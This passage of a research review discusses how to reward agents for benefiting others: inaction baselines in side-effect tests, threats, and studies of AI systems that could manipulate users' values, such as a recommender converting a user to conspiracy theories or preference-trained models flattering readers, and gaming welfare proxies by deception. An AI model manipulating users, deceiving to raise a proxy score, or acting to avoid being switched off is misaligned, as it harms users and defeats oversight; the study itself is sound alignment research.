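where the designer chooses β. Most of their distance measures depend on which situations the agent can still reach or how much reward it could still earn. They tried three baselines in small grid worlds: the starting situation, the situation if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the situation if it had done nothing at the last step.

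In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast without touching the dish. When the baseline was the starting situation, most of the penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the person eating the sushi counted as a change. Both do-nothing baselines avoided this, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. Likewise, if the baseline were the starting situation, an influencer would get credit or blame for whatever other agents did by themselves.

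In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing since the start, so a penalty with that baseline counted the rescued vase as a deviation. Under most versions of this penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back. It didn't put the vase back when the penalty used a different baseline, in which the agent did nothing only at the last step. A bonus for benefit wouldn't create this problem, because it doesn't penalise changes that help.

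Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, recommended running the baseline from the start after all. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the baseline is doing nothing at the current step, the agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the forecast already includes the broken vase. After that, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With a baseline that runs from the start, the agent does have a reason to close it.

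They tested this baseline with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. Without the baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode, to keep tasks involving the sushi possible, but it never did so with the baseline. A version that used a neural network to approximate the reward interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The hungry person is part of the environment and doesn't learn, so the experiments show how each baseline affects the agent's incentives but not how another learning agent would respond.

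A bonus for benefit behaves differently in the shopping example. Suppose the vase's owner would lose 8 if it broke. Even with a baseline of doing nothing at each step, the signed bonus subtracts 8 for opening the door and adds 8 for closing it, so the influencer has a reason to close it. The gains-only bonus adds 8 for closing the door but subtracts nothing for opening it, so it rewards the influencer for creating a danger and then removing it.

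Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that neither inaction baseline is adequate. An agent should undo by-products of its task, such as the open door, but not the intended result, such as the rescue of the vase. A baseline of inaction from the start encourages the agent to undo both, while one that restarts at each step encourages it to undo neither. One proposed remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward could outweigh the penalty for later side effects, that some tasks have no clear end, and that the agent would gain a reason to avoid being switched off.

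They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. A car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a similar problem on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. An influencer that controls something others depend on could exploit this by getting credit for every moment it didn't let them crash.

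### Threats and thefts

Suppose an agent holds 10, and the influencer threatens to destroy all of it unless the agent hands over 6. The agent complies and keeps 4. It is 4 better off than if the influencer had carried out the threat and 6 worse off than if the influencer had been absent.

The carried-out threat can become the baseline by accident, though a designer would be unlikely to choose it. Suppose the influencer sets a trap that will destroy everything the agent has unless the influencer switches it off. If the baseline is now the influencer doing nothing, switching off the trap after the agent has paid 6 counts as a benefit of 4. The gains-only bonus gives the influencer 4 on top of the 6 it has extorted. The signed bonus subtracts 10 for setting the trap and adds 4 for switching it off, for a total of −6, the same as in the comparison with the influencer's absence.

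Even with the right baseline, the influencer may profit from the threat. At a weight of 0.5, the signed bonus subtracts 3 from its reward, but it keeps the 6 it gained from the threat, for a net gain of 3. Because the influencer gains exactly what the other agent loses, the signed bonus deters the threat only at a weight above 1. A gains-only bonus measured against the influencer's absence neither rewards nor penalizes the threat.

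Measuring benefit against what would have happened without the influencer gives an odd result when a third agent would have done something worse. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals 1 dollar from Bob, who has 2. Eve, a better thief, was about to steal both dollars but gives up because Alice has already robbed him. Without Alice, Bob would have had nothing, so by this measure her theft leaves him 1 dollar better off. Richens and colleagues count the theft as harm by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed in the comparison. Since Eve took nothing, Bob would have had 2 dollars without Alice's theft.

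Richens and colleagues don't hold third agents' behaviour fixed in every case. In a second example, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots Bob to spare him the torture. The causal structure is the same as in the first example, but here they include what Eve would have done and conclude that Alice did not harm Bob. They choose the calculation according to which effects seem morally relevant, and a designer would have to make that choice before training. If a program always held third agents' behaviour fixed, an influencer would get no credit for keeping a real attacker away.

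### What the other agent could fairly expect

Now suppose a swimmer is about to lose everything it has, again worth 10, and a rescuer charges 6 to save it. The swimmer keeps 4, as the threatened agent did, but it would have kept nothing without the rescuer, so it is 4 better off. Comparing with the rescuer's absence therefore distinguishes the rescue from the threat, but under this baseline the rescue counts as a benefit at any price below 10. To object to the price, we need a standard for what the swimmer could fairly expect.

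Philosophers face the same question when they distinguish harming somebody from failing to benefit them. In a well-known example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but it would be strange to say that Batman harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, explain this with a default utility. An action harms a person only if it leaves them below the default and causes a worse outcome than an alternative would have. The default is having no clubs if Robin had no reason to expect them, but it includes clubs if he has been Batman's caddy for years and has received them every season. Beckers and colleagues also hold that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips.

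Richens and colleagues use a default action instead. When a doctor fails to treat a patient, the default is the treatment that the guidelines require, but when a bystander fails to treat the patient, the default is doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines may still cause a terrible allergic reaction, yet the harm is zero under the formula if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should be no treatment when the question is whether the drug did harm.

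They also raise an objection to default utilities. Suppose Alice steals from Bob and Eve pays him back. Bob is no worse off than his default, so by that definition Alice has done no harm. The same would be true of any influencer whose damage was repaired by a third agent. Both papers leave the choice of default to the person applying the definition.

Whether an action counts as a benefit also depends on which options the influencer had. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hits a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its passenger, Bob. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, hitting the fence saved Bob from something worse. If it could also have warned Bob, and he could have avoided both obstacles, hitting the fence left him worse off than he needed to be. A baseline that averages over the influencer's options, or uses the best one, also depends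 on which options the designer includes.

Learning agents can also measure benefit against a cooperative standard. Zhou and colleagues based their Reciprocators' running balance partly on approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an earlier method that tallies how much an opponent has gained compared with a fully cooperative policy. The agent has this policy in advance, so an opponent can't lower the standard by behaving badly.

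A high standard works poorly with a gains-only bonus. If the standard is an open door, opening the door only meets it and earns no bonus. If the standard is that the swimmer keeps all 10, charging 6 for a rescue scores −6 and letting the swimmer drown scores −10. The signed bonus is still 4 higher for the rescue, but the gains-only bonus is zero in both cases.

### What each baseline requires

The table shows the value influence in each case. The first column assumes the influencer always behaves this way. The second covers only the influencer's last action. The fourth uses one possible fair standard, under which the other agent keeps what it started with.

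| | Own average | Doing nothing at this step | Absent from the start | Fair standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a shut door | 0 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Shuts an open door and reopens it | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes 6 by threatening with a trap | 0 | +4 | −6 | −6 |
| Charges 6 for a rescue | 0 | +4 | +4 | −6 |
| Steals 1 before another thief takes 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The influencer's own average is the easiest to calculate. It requires the influencer's policy and an estimate of the other agent's value after each possible action. Wang et al. and Zhou et al. both trained networks to make such estimates.

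To compare an action with doing nothing, the designer must decide which action counts as doing nothing. In Cleanup, an agent that stands still lets waste build up. The program must also forecast delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues did this with a perfect model of their grid worlds.

To compare the outcome with what would have happened in the influencer's absence, the program has to simulate the whole episode without it, including what the other agents would have done. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings, so a passive agent isn't the same as an absent one. For example, an influencer that has often made threats might receive payment just by standing there. If the baseline were doing nothing, the influencer would be counted as having caused no loss.

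Removing the influencer for one episode may not be enough either, because the other agents learned alongside it and may have come to rely on its help or give in to its threats. A complete comparison would require retraining them without it. Lindner and colleagues also warn that in some environments a small action changes almost everything that follows. The program might then have to average over many simulated episodes to separate the influencer's help from chance.

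A fair standard needs no simulation if the designer can state in advance what each agent should have in every situation. A cooperative standard needs a policy that achieves cooperation, but in a hard social dilemma the designer may have hoped the influence bonus would help agents find one.

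## Benefit judged by whose values?

Judging whether influence benefited an agent requires a set of values as well as a baseline to compare the outcome with. The examples so far used the influenced agent's values and mostly assumed that they stayed the same. But influence can change what an agent wants, so an agent may approve afterwards of influence it would have rejected beforehand.

### When the reward function changes

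Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the influencer is an AI system and the influenced agent is its user.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward function, which assigns a reward to each action in each situation. This model has a family of them, one for every state of mind the person could be in. The system's actions can change both the situation and the person's state of mind. Any of these functions can rate any action, so a person can have an opinion today about what the system should do after their state of mind has changed.

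In the main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. He rates each step as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system runs for three steps. If it always shows conspiracies, original Bob rates the first step at −100 and converted Bob rates the next two at 100 each. His approval at each moment adds up to 100, compared with 30 if the system does nothing. Over two steps, the totals would be 0 for conversion and 20 for doing nothing, so conversion scores higher only once the third step is included. An influencer with a signed bonus based on this sum, and inaction as the baseline, would earn 70 for converting Bob against his original wishes.

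Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two reward functions, predictable effects and an irreversible change. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it, adding up current approval favours the change once the system plans far enough ahead.

Lowering Bob's first rating below −100 may not fix the sum. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, that rating should arguably be low enough to outweigh everything that follows, but converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. The sum also assumes that a point of approval means the same before and after the change. In another example from the paper, the original person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed person rates them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points, yet three steps of inaction total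 15, while two steps of influence followed by inaction total 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The sum favours an influence that the person never wants, because the changed person rates everything higher.

### Initial, current and final values

A designer could instead judge every step by the values the person started with, or by the values they end up with. For Bob, the three-step totals are then

| | Initial values | Current values | Final values |
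|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracies | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show conspiracies | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Judging benefit by a person's initial values works best when the person has foreseen that they will be tempted. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, the assistant gives her the help she wanted by refusing. Judging by initial values also means that the system gains nothing merely because the person's mind changes.

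The case for current values is that the person who makes the second request has to live with the answer. Alice may have changed her mind for good reasons, and an assistant that kept refusing would override her. Final values have the advantage of hindsight, since a student who resented learning an instrument may later be the best judge of whether it was worthwhile. But they also give the influencer the most freedom to manipulate. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

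Existing training methods come close to some of these choices. Carroll and colleagues liken training recommender systems on clicks over time to maximizing the sum of current approval. They liken a common way of training language models, in which people read responses and then choose between them, to judging by final values. Under this second method, a response that flatters or misleads its readers may win their approval.

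The ratings alone cannot determine which values to use. In a second story with the same ratings, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who object to converting Bob would accept nudging Diana, but a formula that uses only the ratings has to treat both cases alike.

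### The would-be poet

Judging benefit by a person's initial values can trap that person, even though it seems cautious because it gives no credit for winning them over. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he will hate being a poet once he becomes one.

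If benefit is judged by Derek's initial values, the best policy is to get him to write poetry and keep him writing it forever. His later self rates this life at −10 per step, but that rating doesn't count. The system has changed his values while serving his initial ones, and he has to keep following a plan he no longer endorses.

Judging benefit by a person's initial values can also lock those values in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returned to his original views, the system would convert him again. Asking him regularly what he wants might not help, because as long as the influence works, he will keep asking for more of it.

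### Influence that every possible self would accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require choosing one set of values. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

expected total reward under the policy ≥ expected total reward under inaction

according to every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if the person could come to have it under some policy that the system might follow. Each one judges the whole course of events, including the parts in which the person has different values.

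Inaction always passes this test, since it is never worse than itself. To rule out policies that waste an opportunity, the system must also choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one.

For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. Taylor as a cook would prefer cooking and Taylor as a teacher would prefer teaching, but all the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst. Encouraging either career passes both steps of the test, and doing nothing fails the second. The test doesn't determine which career the system should encourage.

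The first step works like a rule requiring unanimous consent from every possible self, so it doesn't require comparing how strongly those selves feel. But unlike an agent's acceptance of a contract, this consent is hypothetical, and most of the selves may never exist.

A single objection blocks a policy, so the test often permits only inaction. Original Bob vetoes any policy that shows him conspiracies, and tired Diana vetoes any nudge. Selves that only bad behaviour could produce also have a veto. If a tutor could indoctrinate a pupil, one reachable self might be a fanatic who objected to ordinary lessons, and that objection would count even if the tutor never indoctrinated anybody. Giving an influencer more ways to do harm can therefore reduce the good that the test allows it to do.

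The test can also approve influence that makes a person's life worse. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Both his original self and his more anxious selves prefer two units to one. The paper's comparison of objectives lists frightening him as a policy that passes the test, though Carroll and colleagues find it hard to say whether this is acceptable.

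By his own ratings at the time, however, the man goes from −1 a day to −5. The unanimous test misses this loss because each self's anxiety affects its ratings of action and inaction equally, and so cancels out when the two are compared. None of the reward functions in the test counts becoming anxious as a loss.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared this test with seven other objectives. The table shows the best policy under each for Bob, Derek and Diana, who start out unconverted, ambitious and tired, respectively.

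| What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward by current values | Converts | Does nothing | Nudges |
| Reward by final values | Converts | Encourages until the last step | Nudges |
| Reward by initial values | Does nothing | Encourages | Does nothing |
| Reward by the values the person would have had without the system | Does nothing | Encourages | Does nothing |
| Reward by current values, without altering how values develop | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
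| Reward at the next step only, by current values | Does nothing | Encourages | Does nothing |
| Reward by one set of values the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability with the Pareto step | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

They considered it undesirable to convert Bob or push Derek into poetry, and were unsure about nudging Diana. Apart from an objective with hand-picked values, only two objectives avoid both undesirable policies, and under those two the agent does nothing in all three cases.

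A system that plans only one step ahead seems safe for Bob, because the first step of conversion is unpleasant. But it fails in another example, where misleading headlines please a reader immediately and leave them disillusioned later. A system that plans further ahead would take the disillusionment into account. Shortening the planning period therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

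Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy when values change. A designer has to either accept a system that often does nothing or decide which influences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

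These are small, invented cases with known reward functions. They prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The paper argues that if the choice is difficult even with perfect knowledge of what each self wants, better measurement won't remove the difficulty.

### Changed rewards and changed beliefs

Most agents in social-dilemma experiments have fixed extrinsic rewards. For example, an apple in Cleanup gives a reward of 1 whatever the influencer does. The influencer instead changes the other agent's policy and its critic's estimate of future reward, which are closer to habits and beliefs than to desires.

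This makes the problem of whose values to use much easier. Suppose the influencer falsely signals that the apple worth 10 is on the left. A trusting agent's critic may predict a return of 10, but the agent goes left and finds nothing. The agent's opinion changes because it was wrong about a fact, and its actual return of 0 reveals the mistake. Original Bob and converted Bob may both know all the facts and still want different things, so no later observation can resolve their disagreement in the same way.

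Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function. In practice, methods that infer people's wants from their choices mix up those wants with beliefs, moods and biases. Even when a designer can separate wants from the rest, the objective has to rate outcomes using accurate beliefs, or the influencer could raise its score by deceiving the other agent.

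Rewards that other agents supply are a borderline case. LIO rewarded a learner for staying silent, and whether this benefited the learner depends on whether the designer counts that reward. The designer must also choose whether to count an inequality penalty, because an influencer can make an agent with such a penalty worse off just by increasing its own reward.

The full problem appears in a game when an agent's actions change its tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of Overcooked in which a human player enjoys some tasks more than others. Each finished dish earns 25 points and requires three onions and one plate. The player also gets θ points for each onion delivered and 1 − θ for each plate, where θ is between 0 and 1. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

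A player who likes only plates gets 1 extra point per dish, while one who likes only onions gets 3 if they do all the onion deliveries. A robot that maximises current or final approval can therefore gain by blocking the plates until the player takes up onions and learns to like them. A robot that maximises approval by the player's initial values would instead stop a plate-lover from ever trying onions, even when trying them would raise the score. This is a thought experiment, and Carroll and colleagues did not train agents on it.

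### Approval before and after

A person's possible selves could also share a decision without each having a veto. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew considers choices that may change what a person values, such as whether to have a child. He suggests treating oneself as a collective of selves with different values. According to Carroll and colleagues, his theory takes a weighted average of what these selves want.

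In Bob's case, the answer depends on how much weight his original and converted selves each get. If they count equally, showing conspiracies averages 0 per step and doing nothing averages −45, so the system should convert him. Doing nothing scores higher only if original Bob gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight. Pettigrew's theory concerns a person's own decisions and doesn't prescribe equal weights. Carroll and colleagues object that a person who reconsiders the weights at each decision may end up with inconsistent plans. They also point out that Bob's original ratings may already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later.

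Philosophers and legal scholars have discussed a simpler test for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. The test is whether the nudge makes people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they took. If somebody would be equally glad to have become a parent or to have remained childless, their later approval would justify a nudge in either direction.

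Later approval is even weaker evidence when the influence produced it. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew therefore proposed a stricter test, under which the person must agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial. Converting Bob fails this test because he objects beforehand. At each point, the person makes an overall judgement that gives some weight to their values at other times as well as their current ones, so even tired Diana might approve of a nudge if she gave enough weight to what she would want later. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as generalising this test to policies with many steps.

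When influence is gradual, the test's result depends on when the person gives their approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a relationship that begins with a smile, then coffee, then dinner. No single step transforms anybody, but decades later the person's whole outlook has changed. An influencer could likewise change somebody's views so slowly that they approved of each step both before and after it, even though they would have rejected the final result at the start. To detect this, the test has to use the original person's judgment of the whole course of influence, as unambiguous desirability does.

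*Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits the size of gradual changes to a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and caps both the total difference and the change at each step. The total cap prevents many small steps from adding up to a conversion. But the caps treat equally large changes alike, so they would restrict Diana's trainer as much as Bob's recommender.

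People's preferences shift during ordinary use of AI systems. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to an AI daily for four weeks. The share who preferred an AI for personal conversations rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned to discuss personal matters, and from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent among those who could discuss anything. It barely changed among those who discussed non-personal topics, going from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent. The difference between the groups suggests that the conversations caused the shift, but it doesn't show whether the participants had discovered something useful or come to want something worse for them.

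Which values should be used to judge the benefit depends partly on how the agent's values changed. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. A rule against all influence on values meets only the first requirement. However, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that the reasons for an individual's change are hard to identify, even from choices recorded over time. The same shift could mean that a person has thought a question through or that their answers are unstable.

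## Can another agent's welfare be estimated without being gamed?

A baseline and a set of values define what counts as a benefit, but calculating the influencer's reward also requires a number for that benefit in each situation. That number comes from a welfare estimate, meaning any quantity the reward uses to represent how well the influenced agent is doing. If the influencer can raise the estimate without helping the influenced agent, the estimate is an exploitable proxy.

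A designer can get a welfare estimate from at least six sources.

| Source | What somebody must observe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent's rewards | Its reward at every step | Rewards come late and include luck |
| Its critic, shared during training | The critic and what the agent perceives | The critic makes errors and shares the agent's false beliefs |
| Values inferred from its behaviour | Its situations and actions | Many sets of values fit the same behaviour |
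| The influencer's own value function | The other agent's situation | The two agents may want different things |
| Self-report | A rating or signal from the agent | The agent may be mistaken or may exaggerate |
| The range of choices open to it | Where it can go next | The extra options may be useless |

Rewards are the hardest of these to fake, because an agent deceived into expecting an apple still receives nothing when it doesn't find one. But rewards may arrive long after the help that led to them, and they are rarely visible outside a simulation. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) raises this objection to methods that need other agents' rewards or value estimates.

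The other agent's critic responds sooner, but in the apple example a lie the agent trusts raises the critic's estimate from 5 to 10, just as a true signal would. A bonus that covers only this step therefore gives the influencer 5 for lying. When the agent finds nothing, the estimate falls from 10 to 0, and if the bonus also covers that step, the influencer loses 10 and ends up with −5. After a true signal the estimate falls by the same amount, but the agent's reward of 10 offsets the fall, so the influencer keeps its 5. A lie can therefore raise the critic's estimate without benefiting the influencer, provided the bonus continues until the agent discovers the truth.

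### Why predicting actions is not enough

In their third experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model of the others so that it could calculate its own influence bonus. The model learned to predict every other agent's next action from the agents' previous actions and the influencer's own view of the game. The influencer received the bonus only when the other agent was in view, because that made the predictions more accurate. They acknowledged that this might encourage agents to stay close together.

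A model could perfectly predict another agent's actions and still provide no information about that agent's welfare. In the apple example, it would correctly predict that the agent goes left after the signal "left", whether or not the apple is there. The prediction supplies the probabilities in the influence formula, but calculating value influence requires the return that follows from the action.

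The restriction to agents in view would also be a problem for a bonus that rewards benefit to others. If the influencer shut a door on another agent and walked away, the harm that followed out of sight would not reduce its bonus.

To infer an agent's values from its actions, a designer has to assume that the agent tends to choose what is good for it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses this assumption to look for a reward function under which the observed behaviour makes sense. Usually many reward functions fit. An agent that always walks to the nearest red apple would take the same route whether it valued red apples at 1 or at 100. The signed bonus depends on this number, which determines how much of its own reward the influencer should give up to help the agent.

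The assumption also fails in the cases that matter most. An agent that goes left because it believes a lie looks like an agent that wanted to go left. If the program infers that going left is valuable to the agent, it will count the lie as a benefit. Likewise, an agent that hands over 6 under threat looks like one that wanted to hand it over.

### Putting oneself in the other agent's place

An influencer that already knows what is good for itself could assume that the same things are good for others. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that does this. It learns an ordinary value function for itself. At each step, the program also constructs an imaginary situation in which the two agents have swapped places, and uses the same function to value it. A second value function, which chooses the agent's actions, learns from the target

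β × own value + (1 − β) × discounted value of the swapped situation

Here "own value" is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next, and β is the agent's selfishness. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary learner.

In the first of two tests, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned 1 for each step it survived, up to 500, with no penalty for harming the cat. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, because they had learned that being harmed in a collision was bad for themselves. They also learned more slowly and survived less well, since removing the cat removed the only danger, but they eventually learned to survive without harming it.

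In the second test, the robot shared nine batteries with a simulated human. The first battery an agent collected was worth 1, the second 0.9, and so on, so one agent taking all nine would earn 5.4, while a split of five and four would be worth 7.4 in total. The robot took fewer batteries as its selfishness fell. At β = 0.5 the two agents' earnings were closest, and at 0.25 the robot collected fewer batteries than the human.

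These results, each averaged over five runs, show that an agent can reduce harm without seeing any other agent's reward. But in both tests the other agent shared the robot's interests. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. A robot that used its own values to estimate the cat's welfare would count pushing the cat towards the socket as a benefit.

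The method also assumes that the other agent is as competent as the robot. It scores the swapped situation by the best action the robot could take there, but the human in the test wandered at random and would often have missed a nearby battery. The program also has to know where the other agent is and construct what the robot would see from that position. In the tests it did this even when the cat was out of the robot's view.

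*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* averages over several of the agent's own value functions, so the estimate depends less on any single task. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the other agent's situation before valuing it. Suppose the learning agent collects green pellets and the other collects red ones. A neural network learns to change the other agent's situation just enough that the learning agent would choose the action the other agent took. In this case it swaps the colours. The learning agent then values the changed situation with its own value function.

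This allows for different and even opposing goals. A person can also inspect the redrawn picture to check what the program has inferred. Senadeera and colleagues tested it in two games where the learning agent could help the other agent and two where the agents were adversaries. They report more stable estimates and say they did not aim to outperform the best existing methods.

The translation also puts the other agent's values on the learning agent's own scale. Senadeera and colleagues count this as an advantage because the program can add the two agents' values without adjusting them. But the shared scale is an assumption. If the learning agent earns 10 per pellet, it will treat the other agent's pellets as worth about 10, even if they are worth 1 or 1,000 to that agent. And because the network learns from actions, a deceived agent would mislead it just as it would mislead inverse reinforcement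 learning.

### Choice as a stand-in for unknown goals

An influencer that knows nothing about another agent's goals could still try to give that agent more options. The justification is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals benefit from many of the same things, such as resources and staying alive. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, cite a mathematical result that, under certain symmetry conditions, most reward functions favour actions that keep more future states available. Because the result covers most goals rather than all of them, it doesn't guarantee that any particular agent will benefit.

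They define three measures of the choice open to an agent, which they call the leader:

- Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, −Σ p(state) × log p(state), which also takes account of how likely each state is.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

If the leader is equally likely to end up in any of four places, its entropic choice is 2 bits. If it ends up in one of them 97 per cent of the time and in each of the others 1 per cent of the time, its entropic choice is about 0.24 bits, although its discrete choice is still 4.

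Franzmeyer and colleagues trained leaders to pursue a goal, froze their policies and then trained a helper to maximise how much choice a leader had. In the first test, a leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future, but not when it had a short look-ahead and a low discount factor.

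The second test used a harder game in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, a leader had 55.3 per cent of the highest possible immediate choice and 94.3 per cent of the highest possible reward. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 19.1 and 4.0 per cent. A helper trained to raise the leader's choice eventually helped the leader almost as much as one trained on the leader's own reward.

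In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. They did better than helpers that shared the leader's reward, perhaps because the choice measure gave feedback at every step, while the reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader. But in both games, the program calculated choice directly from the leader's policy, so the results don't show how well a helper would do if it had to estimate choice by watching the leader.

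A fourth test involved no movement. A helper received one unit each of three resources at every step and divided them between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of the three. When the helper divided them at random, 33.6 per cent of attempts to consume a resource failed. The failure rate was 8.1 per cent for a helper trained on the consumers' rewards and between 7.1 and 8.2 per cent for helpers that maximised choice. Results varied widely between trials, so the rates for these two kinds of helper are effectively the same.

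### When more choice does not help

In a counterpart to the door test, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, where the leader could reach it without help. With a short look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper blocked the corridor's entrance, because the leader could reach more states in open space than in the corridor. This kept the leader from the apple. With a long look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper stayed out of the way.

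Franzmeyer and colleagues present the failure as avoidable with the right settings. But they could tell which settings were right because they knew where the apple was, and the method is meant to help agents whose goals are unknown. An earlier method they tested, *Assistance via Empowerment*, was even more sensitive to its settings. Of the look-aheads from 1 to 12 steps, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so 2 was the only setting that worked in both tests.

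Information causes a different problem. In the apple example, a signal that the agent follows reduces both its discrete and its immediate choice.

| | Influenced agent earns | Discrete choice | Immediate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 5 on average | 2 | 1 bit |
| True signal, agent follows | 10 | 1 | 0 bits |
| False signal, agent follows | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

An influencer that maximised either measure would keep quiet, because both depend on what the agent is likely to do and so cannot distinguish an agent with many good options from one that does not know what to do.

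Empowerment avoids this by measuring what an agent could do. It is the most information that the agent's actions could carry about its own future state. In the apple example it is 1 bit in every row, since the agent can always go either way. An influencer that maximised the agent's empowerment would therefore have no reason to keep quiet or to prefer the truth to a lie.

Shah and colleagues calculated empowerment for several agents at once, treating each agent's actions as noise in the others' control over their own futures. An altruistic agent in their model chooses the action that most increases the empowerment of one other agent. They tested this with two pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon, where each agent could turn only its own hinge. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, neither pendulum reached the upright position with a torque below about 0.5. When the right-hand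 agent worked to empower the left-hand one, the left-hand pendulum stood upright across a much larger range of torques, including some at which it could not have done so alone.

They also simulated a flock of 100 agents that tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Ninety-nine of them maximised the empowerment of a single leader, measured by its control over its own heading. The leader's empowerment rose, and it ended up moving against the rest of the flock, who were all heading the same way. This helped the leader if it wanted to be free to turn, but harmed it if it wanted to travel with the others. The experiment shows that agents can increase another agent's control, but because it included no task reward, it doesn't show that the other agent is better off.

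The designer also has to decide which part of the future counts, which already involves guessing what the other agent wants. Shah and colleagues measured control over angles in both systems, and expect other choices to produce different behaviour.

### Choosing what the estimate overrates

An influencer that picks the action with the highest estimated benefit to another agent will tend to overestimate that benefit, even if the estimates are unbiased and nobody has manipulated them. Suppose ten actions have no effect on the other agent's welfare, and each estimate is off by an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest of the ten estimates will be 1.54 on average.

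| Worthless actions compared | Average estimate for the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

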